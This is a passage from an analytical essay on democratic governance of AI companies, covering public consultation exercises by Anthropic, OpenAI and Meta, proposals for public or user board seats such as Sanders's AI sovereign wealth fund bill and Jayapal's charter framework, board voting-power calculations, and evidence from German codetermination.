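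The organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or technically infeasible, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. They kept only statements with enough support in both of the opinion groups that emerged. This excluded a statement putting the common good before individual rights, and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The method was therefore good at finding what people agreed on, but it did not settle their main disagreement.

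About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's constitution. This model was about as capable and helpful as one trained on the company's own constitution, and it showed less social bias. Anthropic had not promised to adopt any of the public's clauses, but Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one to train a model it released.

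OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public might help decide what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners built prototype tools, such as video deliberation software and platforms for crowdsourced audits. VentureBeat reported that many of the winning teams found public opinion could change from day to day, and that they had trouble reaching people across digital and cultural divides. The grants did not oblige OpenAI to follow any public decision.

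Meta, Facebook's parent company, used deliberative polls. Its October 2023 forum on chatbots involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants discussed and rated proposals, including some on whether chatbots may be offensive. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, by Meta's then governance director (Broxmeyer 2024), described the results as feedback on principles that chatbots could reflect. Meta was free to ignore the results. A forum on AI agents followed in October 2024.

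### What followed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next exercise came closer to company policy. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Researchers compared their rankings with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers proposed changes based on these disagreements, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected their views. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

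Anthropic consulted far more people about a less specific question. Landemore writes that in 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the model's new constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

Meta held another forum in November 2025, on AI wearables such as smart glasses. The report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers the trade-offs of sharing data with these devices and who should decide where people may use them.

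### Six levels of power

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare such exercises. Their Democracy Levels framework, which borrows from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, ranks them by how much of a decision the company hands over:

- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A democratic process advises the company, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask.
- **Level 2:** The process writes the actual rules, and they take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it set beforehand.
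- **Level 3:** The decision is binding, and the company has no veto.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, for example before any new model goes on sale.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 survey belongs there by the same test. OpenAI's earlier grants barely reach that level, since they paid for methods of giving advice more than for advice itself.

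Facebook's votes were formally close to level 4, because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but the quorum kept them at level 1 in practice. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, operates at level 4 when it rules on a single post, but its broader policy advice is not binding, and Meta did not design it to represent users.

### Market research or practice for something better

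The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, wrote that OpenAI's programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". It pointed out that the experiments had no connection to the company's release decisions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue more generally that a company running its own consultation picks the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible, so it can leave out whatever threatens its business.

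Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, on which consultation without power counts as tokenism. They think participation needs legal "teeth" and that people with real control could refuse to have a system built at all. None of the companies offered participants that choice.

Some of these exercises resemble market research more than others. Asking people about smart glasses is close to what any manufacturer might do before selling them. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their data, which few firms do with customer surveys, so outsiders can check where each company departed from what people wanted.

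Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory, defend these exercises as a way to build "democratic muscle". A company that binds itself too early may have to carry out a decision made by badly informed or unrepresentative people. In OpenAI's survey, for example, participants could judge erotic content without having to think about children's safety. Ovadya and colleagues also argue that clear levels make it easier to notice when a company claims to be more democratic than it is.

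This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it becomes less convincing with each repetition. If companies were learning to share power, they should have shared more of it by now. The number of people in a single exercise grew from about 1,000 to 81,000, yet none of the exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta described here got past level 1. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic might have reached level 2 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording and rejecting statements. To limit the risk, a company could start with a narrow question, such as how long it keeps deleted conversations.

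### A director for a billion users

If a law gave an AI company's users one seat on its board, someone would have to decide who counts as a user. One person may have three accounts, while a firm with 10,000 staff may have a single contract. Someone would also have to decide how to divide votes between countries. If one country has 200 million users and another has 2 million, one vote per user gives the first country 100 times as much influence as the second, while one vote per country gives each user in the second 100 times as much influence as a user in the first.

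An election would also be vulnerable to low turnout. If a billion people could vote and turnout matched Facebook's last ballot, about 600,000 would take part, and a little over 300,000 votes could win a two-way race. A government, a rival or the company itself might organise that many voters. A quorum would prevent this, but if the company filled the seat whenever turnout fell short, it would again benefit from every abstention. Voters might also ask the company's own chatbot whom to vote for.

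Random selection avoids the turnout problem. An independent organiser could draw a panel of 500 users in proportion to each country's share of users, so a country with 2% would get ten places. The panel could spend several days questioning candidates before it picked a director. Most people invited will decline, as nearly all did in the Norwegian poll on public-sector AI, so the organiser would have to correct for who accepts. A panel that disbands afterwards can't supervise the director, but a new panel each year could decide whether to keep them.

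User associations could do the supervising. Cohen and Suzor argue that people need independent organisations to challenge AI companies, because organising lets them pool money and expertise, though they don't propose a user director. Facebook's history offers some support for their argument. In 2012 the privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website that helped gather the 7,000 comments needed to force the June vote, but turnout then fell far short of the quorum.

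The people who join associations are rarely typical users. A company may also prefer to pick its own critics. In 2009, Facebook planned a user council whose first members would be people it invited for their "insightful and constructive" comments. Associations would therefore do better to nominate candidates, let a random panel choose among them, and monitor the chosen representative's record. An election would add little unless far more people voted than did at Facebook.

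The rest of the board could outvote the users' director, however users chose her. She might also be less cautious than the general public. In Meta's 2023 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that where users and non-users of ChatGPT differed, non-users were generally more cautious, though deliberation usually narrowed the gap. A user director could reasonably press for better terms, more control over data and longer notice before the company retires a model. But when the board considered a release that might endanger people who never use the product, she would represent the people who stood to gain most from the release.

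## Public representation, and regulation as the alternative

A director who represented the whole public could protect people who bear a model's risks but don't use it. The public already elects a legislature, however, which can pass laws that bind every AI company without choosing any company's directors. The strongest alternative to public directors is therefore for a democratic public to govern AI companies by law.

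This view has a good deal in its favour. Every adult citizen can vote for the legislature, whose laws can cover every AI company, while even an excellent public director would influence only one. People already rely on the law to keep aircraft and medicines safe. Supporters of this view can also accept that outsiders deserve a say in dangerous releases, and argue that voting for a government gives them one.

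Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* defends a fairly typical framework. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and pay penalties if they broke the rules. Independent organisations with technical expertise would audit them. A bipartisan draft would turn leading state safety laws into federal law and raise the yearly budget of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

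### Whether voting for a government is enough

Supporters of regulation have to answer González-Ricoy's example of a town whose residents need a vote for the local council even though they also vote in national elections. The comparison works well for employees, who follow managers' orders much as residents follow a council's rules, but less well for outsiders. If the town empties its sewage into a river, the villagers downstream have a serious complaint, but they would normally ask for a national law against dumping rather than seats on the town council. Anyone who wants the public to have seats at an AI company has to explain why a law would not be enough.

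One explanation is that regulators act too late. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, argues that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines don't repair the damage. This is a good objection to laws that only punish, but a poor one to laws that require approval before a release, which is what Jayapal goes on to propose.

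Ferreras's point that regulators know less than the people inside a company is harder to deal with. A larger budget would help. CAISI's yearly budget is $15 million, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Google's best model of 2023.

A government may also be unwilling to regulate. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Donald Trump threatened the frontier AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. In late September 2026, the companies' leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to a group that manages the government's relations with the companies.

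OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own standards body, modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to police themselves. A federal agency supervises the brokers' body, but Austin points out that no agency would supervise this one. She also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". If so many voters want such standards and their government threatens companies that might adopt them, the villagers' confidence in national law starts to look misplaced. But a government that regulates badly might also appoint bad directors.

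### What a director can do and an inspector can't

A public director could easily serve the public worse than an outside regulator. Directors have duties to shareholders and normally have to keep what they learn in the boardroom confidential. Suppose a public director reads test results showing that a new model helps people make weapons, and the other directors vote to release it anyway. In most circumstances she can't take the results to a newspaper. She can keep arguing or resign. An inspector who read the same results could order the company to stop, if the law gave inspectors that power, and she would not have spent years working alongside the people she was overruling.

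The public director may even do some harm. The company could point out that a representative of the public took part in the decision, and people who don't know how she voted might assume she agreed.

A public director can influence decisions earlier than a regulator can. A board may discuss what kind of system to build a year before there is any model for an inspector to test. It also chooses the chief executive, which regulators rarely do. A sensible design might combine public directors with regulation by giving the directors a legal right to tell the regulator about dangers that the board has decided to accept. Without such a right, a minority director may only be able to record her objections in confidential minutes.

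### Sanders's fund

The most ambitious American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a tax that AI companies pay in newly created stock, giving a public fund half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the fund. Whenever the company later issued stock, including stock for its staff, it would owe the fund an equal amount, so the fund's stake would not shrink.

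The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. That includes the frontier AI developers but also chipmakers and some robot manufacturers. Companies with other kinds of business would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business. Alphabet, for example, could not keep Google DeepMind and YouTube under one roof. (Whether the transfer would violate shareholders' property rights is a separate dispute.)

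A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House prepare. One would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms. They could not own stock in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving the commission.

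The commission would vote the fund's shares to elect as many directors as it could at each company. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it hurt the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for it. This would remove much of the problem posed by directors' duties to shareholders. Confidentiality would still be a problem, because the bill gives the directors no express right to report a danger to a regulator.

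The bill would require the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter. It would also require a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company had done there. But another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from serving as a commissioner, so if the bill is read literally, the report would cover nobody. Congress could easily correct this, and should, because the directors would have more influence over releases than the commissioners would.

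### The power to block

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promises in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill contains no separate veto, so the commission would have to block decisions through ordinary votes. With half the votes, it could stop a merger. Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so the commission would need its directors to stop one.

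Under the usual rules, the commission could probably elect the whole board. It would hold half of all the votes, and because many shareholders don't vote, that would usually be a majority of the votes cast. The result would be a tie only if every other shareholder voted for rival candidates. Sanders talks mostly about blocking decisions, but at some companies his bill might give the government's appointees full control.

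The bill requires companies to hand over stock in proportion "by class of interest", and Anthropic has a class with only one share, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the seven directors. Taken literally, the bill would make Anthropic create a second such share for the fund. The trust and the commission would then each hold half the votes for those four seats, and the bill has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The founders' single share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, raises the same problem.

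### The bill's prospects and what the polls found

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026). Sam Altman had told him that the public should own part of the AI companies, but that he could not support a 50% stake. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

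The public liked the idea much more than senators did. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight. In the survey, 69% supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies "to a publicly controlled fund", in Tilo's wording. Support was 64% when the question mentioned Sanders.

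"Publicly controlled" is an attractive phrase, and support might have been lower for a fund controlled by seven presidential appointees. In the same survey, only 30% trusted the American government more than prominent AI developers to judge whether a model was safe. And 81% wanted the government to have the authority to block risky releases, so ordinary regulation was more popular than the fund, though respondents could want both. These figures don't show how many people want public directors, as opposed to cheaper healthcare or a cheque.

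### Jayapal's charter

Jayapal would rely mainly on regulation but add some seats. Her National AI Charter Act, published on 1 October 2026, is so far only a framework for a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). It is modelled on the charter that a national bank needs before it can open. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Every charter would need renewal after ten years.

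Under the framework's charter conditions, high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would have to certify every quarter that the company was safe and followed the rules, and could be prosecuted for perjury if they lied. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear which companies would need a charter.

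The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and an advocate for the public interest. These three seats are a modest addition to the rest of the framework. A company that would lose its charter for releasing an unsafe model has a strong reason to be careful even if the three directors lose every vote. These directors would probably be most useful as witnesses who could tell whether the executives' quarterly certificates matched what the board had heard.

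Requiring Congress to approve each large company has democratic appeal because elected politicians would have to take responsibility for the decision. The requirement would also let them punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, such as what its chatbot says about them.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Both plans depend on politicians to choose the people who represent the public, or at least to decide which companies may exist. The political theorist Ugur Aytac wants to avoid giving governments so much power, so he has proposed citizen boards of governance. Their members, ordinary citizens chosen by lot, would have authority over the algorithms that decide what people see on large technology platforms. The same design could apply to an AI model's rules or its release.

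Members of a board chosen by lot have no party or campaign donors and can't build a career on pleasing whoever appointed them, and a company can't know years in advance whom it will need to befriend. But they would be inexperienced and depend on staff to brief them, and the staff might end up with most of the power, particularly if they came from the company. Members also wouldn't face re-election, so voters couldn't punish them for bad decisions. Longer, overlapping terms would give members more experience but wouldn't make them accountable to voters.

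The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers companies several options they could adopt without waiting for a law. One is a stakeholder council made up of a changing group of experts and members of the public. It might deal with a company's most divisive questions, and its decisions "may or may not be binding". The council could hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Separate evaluation juries of specialists would score how serious a model's social effects were and judge when the model had exceeded acceptable limits.

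Another option is a golden share, which would let an outside organisation pull an "emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specified ways. This seems the most promising option for preventing dangerous releases. It gives outsiders no part in routine business and costs investors nothing while the company keeps to its mission. Much would depend on who held the share and how precisely the charter described a violation. The holder could act immediately on a term like "releasing a model that fails this test", but lawyers would argue for years over what counted as "endangering humanity".

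A council with one seat would have to rely more on persuasion than on votes. *Shared Code* calls for the council to be independent of the company's leaders, but a company that adopts a council voluntarily can usually abolish it unless the charter prevents that.

### How seats become power

A group's voting power on a board may not match its number of seats. Suppose a board has 12 seats, a motion needs seven votes, and the directors from each group always vote together. If shareholders have five seats, workers four and the public three, any two groups have enough votes to pass a motion, and no group can pass one alone. The public therefore has as much voting power with three seats as the shareholders have with five.

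If one seat moves from the workers to the shareholders, the split becomes 6–3–3. Workers and the public together then have six votes, one short of a majority. This gives the shareholders a veto, though they still need support from one of the other groups to pass anything.

The Banzhaf index measures each group's voting power. A group is critical to a combination of groups that can pass a motion if the motion would fail without it. A group's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all groups.

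With the 6–3–3 split there are three winning combinations. Shareholders can win with either the workers or the public, and both groups are critical in each case. All three groups can also win together, but then only the shareholders are critical, since either of the others could drop out. Of the five times a group is critical, the shareholders account for three, and the workers and the public for one each. The shareholders therefore have 3 ÷ 5 = 60% of the power and the other two groups have 20% each. The public still has three seats, but its share of the power has fallen from a third to a fifth because one seat moved between the other two groups.

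| Seats on a board of 12 | Who can pass a motion | Share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders 5, workers 4, public 3 | Any two groups | A third each |
| Shareholders 6, workers 3, public 3 | Shareholders with at least one other group | Shareholders 60%, workers 20%, public 20% |
| Shareholders 9, public 3 | Shareholders alone | Shareholders 100%, public 0% |
| Public fund 6, other shareholders 6 | Only both together | Half each |

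The last row is roughly what Sanders's promise to "block" decisions would mean if his fund got half the seats. The fund could stop a release, but the other shareholders could also stop a new safety rule. Jayapal's three directors would be closer to the third row if the shareholders elected everyone else. They might have even less influence than three directors who always voted together, since a safety specialist and a union representative won't always agree.

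The index treats every combination of groups as equally likely, but on real boards some groups vote together more often than others. If shareholders and workers both own stock and nearly always want to release the next model, a 5–4–3 board behaves like a 9–3 board on that question. The public's representatives can then rarely change the outcome, even though the index gives them a third of the power.

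### Public directors at the Union Pacific and COMSAT

The United States has tried public directors before. In 1862 Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad to build part of the first line across the continent and supported it with generous public loans and land grants. The president appointed two of its directors. In 1864 Congress increased the number to five, who served alongside 15 directors elected by the stockholders. The government directors could not own the railroad's stock, and the law required at least one of them on every committee.

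They did not prevent one of the century's major corporate scandals. Insiders at the railroad also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the line, and had the railroad pay it far more than the work cost. One government director, the congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873. The rule against owning the railroad's stock did not cover stock in its contractor. Rules for AI companies could leave a similar gap if they don't cover cloud suppliers and chipmakers.

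The other directors had 15 of the 20 votes, so whenever they agreed, the government's five could not change the result. But votes were not the main problem, because the five had access to the committees, and an honest and stubborn director could have objected loudly.

COMSAT, the company Congress created in 1962 to run commercial communications satellites, had a board of 15. The president appointed three directors with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned stock elected six, and the other stockholders elected six. If everyone attended, a motion needed eight votes, so any two of the three groups could pass it together. By the Banzhaf measure of voting power, the three public directors had as much power as either group of six.

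The three presidential appointees probably had less power in practice, because both groups of stockholders wanted the company to make money and would often have voted together. Presidents chose some prominent people, including the trade union leader George Meany, but the law did not give them any explicit special duty to the public. Boards also seldom reveal who voted for what, so it is hard to credit the appointees with any particular decision. COMSAT avoided a scandal like the railroad's and opened the first commercial satellite link across the Atlantic in 1965. But Congress had also placed it under the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated its rates, so a supporter of regulation could fairly argue that the commission protected the public and the three directors contributed little.

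Volkswagen is a more recent comparison. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the company's votes and has two seats on its supervisory board. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) counts Volkswagen among the firms in which public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad. Public ownership did not stop the company from cheating on diesel emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015. The state's representatives may not have known about the cheating. If so, they learned less about the cars from sitting on the board than outsiders did from testing them on the road.

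The three companies are in very different industries, and none of their public directors could veto a dangerous product. Their experience still gives reason not to expect much from a few appointed directors who have no staff or separate duty to the public.

### The government of the day

A government that appoints directors can use them for its own purposes. Under Sanders's bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four commissioners, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held both offices and the presidency, it would choose all seven. The bill would allow no more than four commissioners from one party, but the party in power could fill the other three seats with nonmembers who agree with it.

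The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of some other agencies, so this one might not last. If a president could dismiss commissioners at will, they would tend to vote as the president wished. Under a president who threatens companies that slow down, they might use the public's half of the votes to release models faster.

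The American Action Forum worries about quieter pressure. Directors whom the government did not choose might change their votes for fear of retaliation, and suppliers might compete to have the best relationship with the White House instead of the best product. The group generally favours free markets and would oppose this bill under any president, but its fear is reasonable because a government, unlike ordinary shareholders, has tax inspectors, prosecutors and military contracts.

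The Trump administration has already acquired stakes in more than two dozen companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but object that public debate played little or no part in these deals. They think the important question is whether the public gets a meaningful say in what a handful of companies do. A stake that officials negotiate in private gives the public an asset but no say in how it is used.

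Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* makes a similar complaint from further left. Supporters of nationalisation often assume that state control will carry out the popular will, an assumption the article calls close to "pure fantasy". Choosing public directors by lot would address this problem better than another list of qualifications for presidential appointees. Courts already select jurors in a similar way instead of having the president appoint them.

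Ordinary regulation is also open to political abuse, as the threats of 2026 show, but it has some protection that a shareholder's vote lacks. A company can challenge a regulator's order in court and demand the reasons for it, while a government that owns half the stock can dismiss a chief executive without justifying the decision to a judge.

### Owning a company and regulating it

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders admitted that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

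If the payments did arrive, they would give voters a reason to oppose caution. If regulators delayed several new models and the fund lost a tenth of its value, the yearly budget for payments would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Voters might accept that to avoid a disaster, or they might vote for whoever promised to restore the payments. Kimball (2026) adds in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with half the stock would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

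Small public stakes may create worse regulatory conflicts than larger ones. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes reported talks about a stake that would let the government profit from OpenAI's growth but give it too few votes to control the company. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may see a public stake as insurance against regulation. Sanders similarly told reporters, in an interview that Newsday published, that the companies might hope to "buy off the public" with 5%.

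Most of this conflict comes from the public's right to profits rather than its right to vote. A public body that held a share without profit rights, as Anthropic's trust does, could have a veto over dangerous releases but gain nothing when the stock price rose. The government could still tax AI profits to pay for healthcare or a basic income. That would give it some interest in the companies' success, as it has in every large taxpayer's, but the people deciding on a release would not be managing a $7 trillion portfolio of the companies' stock.

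### People abroad

Sanders's bill begins with the finding that AI derives its value from "humanity’s collective intelligence", and adds that the wealth must benefit humanity. But it would send the payments to Americans and give the votes to American appointees. A Brazilian novelist whose books helped to train a model would receive no payment and have no say in choosing the appointees. Jacobin's article reports that the economist Cecilia Rikap calls this a "nationalist trap" and wants international democratic control instead.

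Under the bill, the fund's directors could consider foreigners' safety, because their duty to promote public safety isn't limited to Americans. But foreigners couldn't remove a director who ignored their safety. They couldn't remove an American regulator either, so their exclusion is no reason to prefer regulation to public directors. Other governments can keep a model out of their own markets, which protects their citizens from a bad product but not from a catastrophe that begins in California.

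A council along the lines of *Shared Code* could do a little better, because the Collective Intelligence Project suggests gathering views from people around the world and the council's members would not have to be American. An organiser could draw members by lot from many countries and give the council a golden share that covered only catastrophic risks. American politicians would have to let a mostly foreign body stop an American company's product, and Congress seems unlikely to agree to that soon. A company could adopt such a council on its own if its founders and investors were willing.

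## The objection from competition

A company that let an outside council stop its releases would have to compete with companies that didn't. Critics worry that people with different interests will run a company slowly and badly, that investors will refuse to fund it, and that rivals will overtake it. These are separate claims. A company with a divided board might still attract plenty of money, and a well-funded company that makes decisions quickly could still lose to a rival that skipped the safety tests.

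### What disagreement costs

Investors own most large firms, but farmers, bus drivers and lawyers own some successful ones. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann (2006) explains this by comparing two sets of costs. The first arises because a firm can take advantage of the people it deals with, for instance by selling farmers fertiliser they can't test. A group that owns the firm doesn't have to fear this, but it takes on the second set of costs, because owners have to supervise the managers and agree with one another. Hansmann adds the owners' costs to the costs that every group bears in its dealings with the firm, and expects ownership to go to the group whose ownership makes the total smallest.

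He thinks disagreement among owners often matters most. Owners spend time learning about the issues and building coalitions. They may also choose badly, because a majority can outvote a minority with much more at stake, or because some owners know more or control the agenda. Both problems get worse as the owners' interests diverge.

Two or three partners with different interests can usually negotiate, but nearly all firms with more owners than that have only one kind of owner. Farmers' cooperatives typically sell a single crop, though selling several would spread their risk. In employee-owned firms, the owners tend to do similar jobs. Leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but reduced disputes.

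Consider an AI company whose investors, workers, users and the public each choose three of its 12 directors. Investors want higher prices, users want lower prices, and workers want better pay. The public's directors may care little about prices or pay and mainly want more safety tests. Suppose another month of testing would cost the investors $30 million, the workers $5 million and the users $5 million, but would spare the public harm worth $100 million on average. The benefits exceed the costs by $60 million, yet the proposal fails by nine votes to three if each group votes for its own interests. The public's directors could win over the workers and users by supporting better pay and lower prices, but such bargaining is slow.

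A board elected only by investors would make the same mistake faster. Hansmann's total covers only a firm's patrons, the people who supply it or buy from it. A stranger who might die in an AI accident isn't a patron, so an arrangement can be efficient in his sense while putting her life at risk. His argument is a better reason for not letting a mixed board decide pay and prices than for keeping the public out of release decisions.

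Hansmann's approach even gives some customers a reason to own the firm. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks. Those banks feared that Bank of America would exploit them once they depended on the card, so it eventually sold Visa to them. Businesses that build products on one AI model have a similar worry. But the banks wanted much the same thing from Visa, while a novelist, a hospital and an arms manufacturer may want very different things from a model.

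He doubted that codetermination could work well, for the same reason. The blog post *Henry Hansmann on codetermination* (2018) reproduces passages from his 1996 book, in which he did not expect the German system to be "highly viable". He noted that no significant number of firms had adopted anything like it unless the law required it. Firms may avoid it because it is inefficient, but shareholders might also reject a system that made the whole firm richer if it left them with a smaller share. A company that adopted it alone might also frighten investors, even if all companies could safely adopt it together.

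### Germany's 1994 reform

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that under codetermination workers would begin "eating it up", meaning the firm, and that the firm would struggle to raise capital. Suppose an investor could spend $100 million on machines that would bring in $130 million. If workers could use their board seats to claim $40 million of that in higher wages once the machines were running, the investor would get back only $90 million and so wouldn't buy them. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

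Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested the prediction using a change in German law. Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, however small the company was. Parliament then dropped the requirement for new corporations with 500 or fewer employees, but existing ones had to keep their worker directors permanently. The cutoff date was set in a last-minute political compromise, so owners had little chance to plan around it.

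The economists compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Older firms might differ from younger ones for reasons unrelated to their boards, so the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. If, for example, the older corporations paid 3% more than the younger ones, and the older limited liability companies paid 2% more, only the remaining percentage point would count as an effect of worker directors.

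They found that worker directors made no clear difference to wages. After they adjusted for the kinds of people each firm employed, their estimates of the increase in pay ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and their simpler comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4%. Workers evidently did not use their seats to take a much larger share of the firm's income, which is the first step in the hold-up argument.

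Firms with worker directors also seemed to have more capital. A summary of the 2021 version of the study puts the difference at 40 to 50 percent, but that figure is very uncertain. A typical estimate for buildings, equipment and other fixed assets is compatible with anything from about 14 percent less capital to three times as much. The results for capital per worker are also positive and somewhat more precise. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a collapse in investment, but weak evidence that worker directors increase it. In the 2019 version, the economists found no clear effect on profits or on what firms paid to borrow.

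### Small effects elsewhere, and one large one

Later research has mostly found small effects too. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021), a summary of a wider review published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that codetermination raises wages by 0 to 1.5%. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report that a 1991 Finnish law giving workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation had small positive effects on wages and larger ones on productivity. They add that a study of large French firms found results similar to those in Germany and Finland, although French industrial relations are much more hostile.

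These effects may be small because worker directors have little power. Jäger and Schoefer point out that worker directors are nearly always in a minority. The effects may also be small because many European firms already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour laws already deal with some of the problems that worker directors might solve. In France, Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux found in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (2025) that employee directors had limited access to board committees and no significant effect on company performance.

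If codetermination does little harm because it shifts little power, supporters of economic democracy can't use it to show that a large shift would be harmless. A worker majority or a public veto might have much larger effects, good or bad.

An older study gives some reason to worry about this. Gorton and Schmid (2004) compared German companies in which workers held half the seats with those in which they held a third, and found that shares in the first group traded at a 31% discount. Share prices measure a company's value to its shareholders, so part of the discount could reflect money that went to workers rather than waste. The size of the discount is also hard to reconcile with owners' behaviour. A 31% loss would give them a strong reason to stop hiring just short of the 2,000-employee threshold, but Jäger and Schoefer report that firms do not appear to cluster below the thresholds in codetermination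 laws.

Even a discount that large would not necessarily stop an AI company from raising money. Suppose a company worth $800 billion wants to sell $80 billion of new shares. The buyers would get about 9% of the enlarged company. If a new law cut the company's value by 31% to $552 billion, they would get about 13% for the same money. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, because the new investors would buy at the lower price. Founders would dislike this, but the company could still raise the money to build a data centre.

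### From German firms to frontier AI

The firms in the German study differed greatly from frontier AI developers. Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees, and most of the corporations were not publicly traded. Jäger and colleagues also excluded firms whose main business was scientific research. Frontier AI developers have to spend billions on chips before they know whether a product will work, and presumably few of the firms in the study had to make a comparable investment.

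German worker directors also tend to want investment, because it protects jobs. Berthold Huber, who represented workers on the board of Siemens, described their aim as "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations". An AI company's staff might likewise support spending on computing. But a public director who thinks the next model is too dangerous may oppose the project that investors are paying for. The German results provide almost no evidence of how investors would respond to her.

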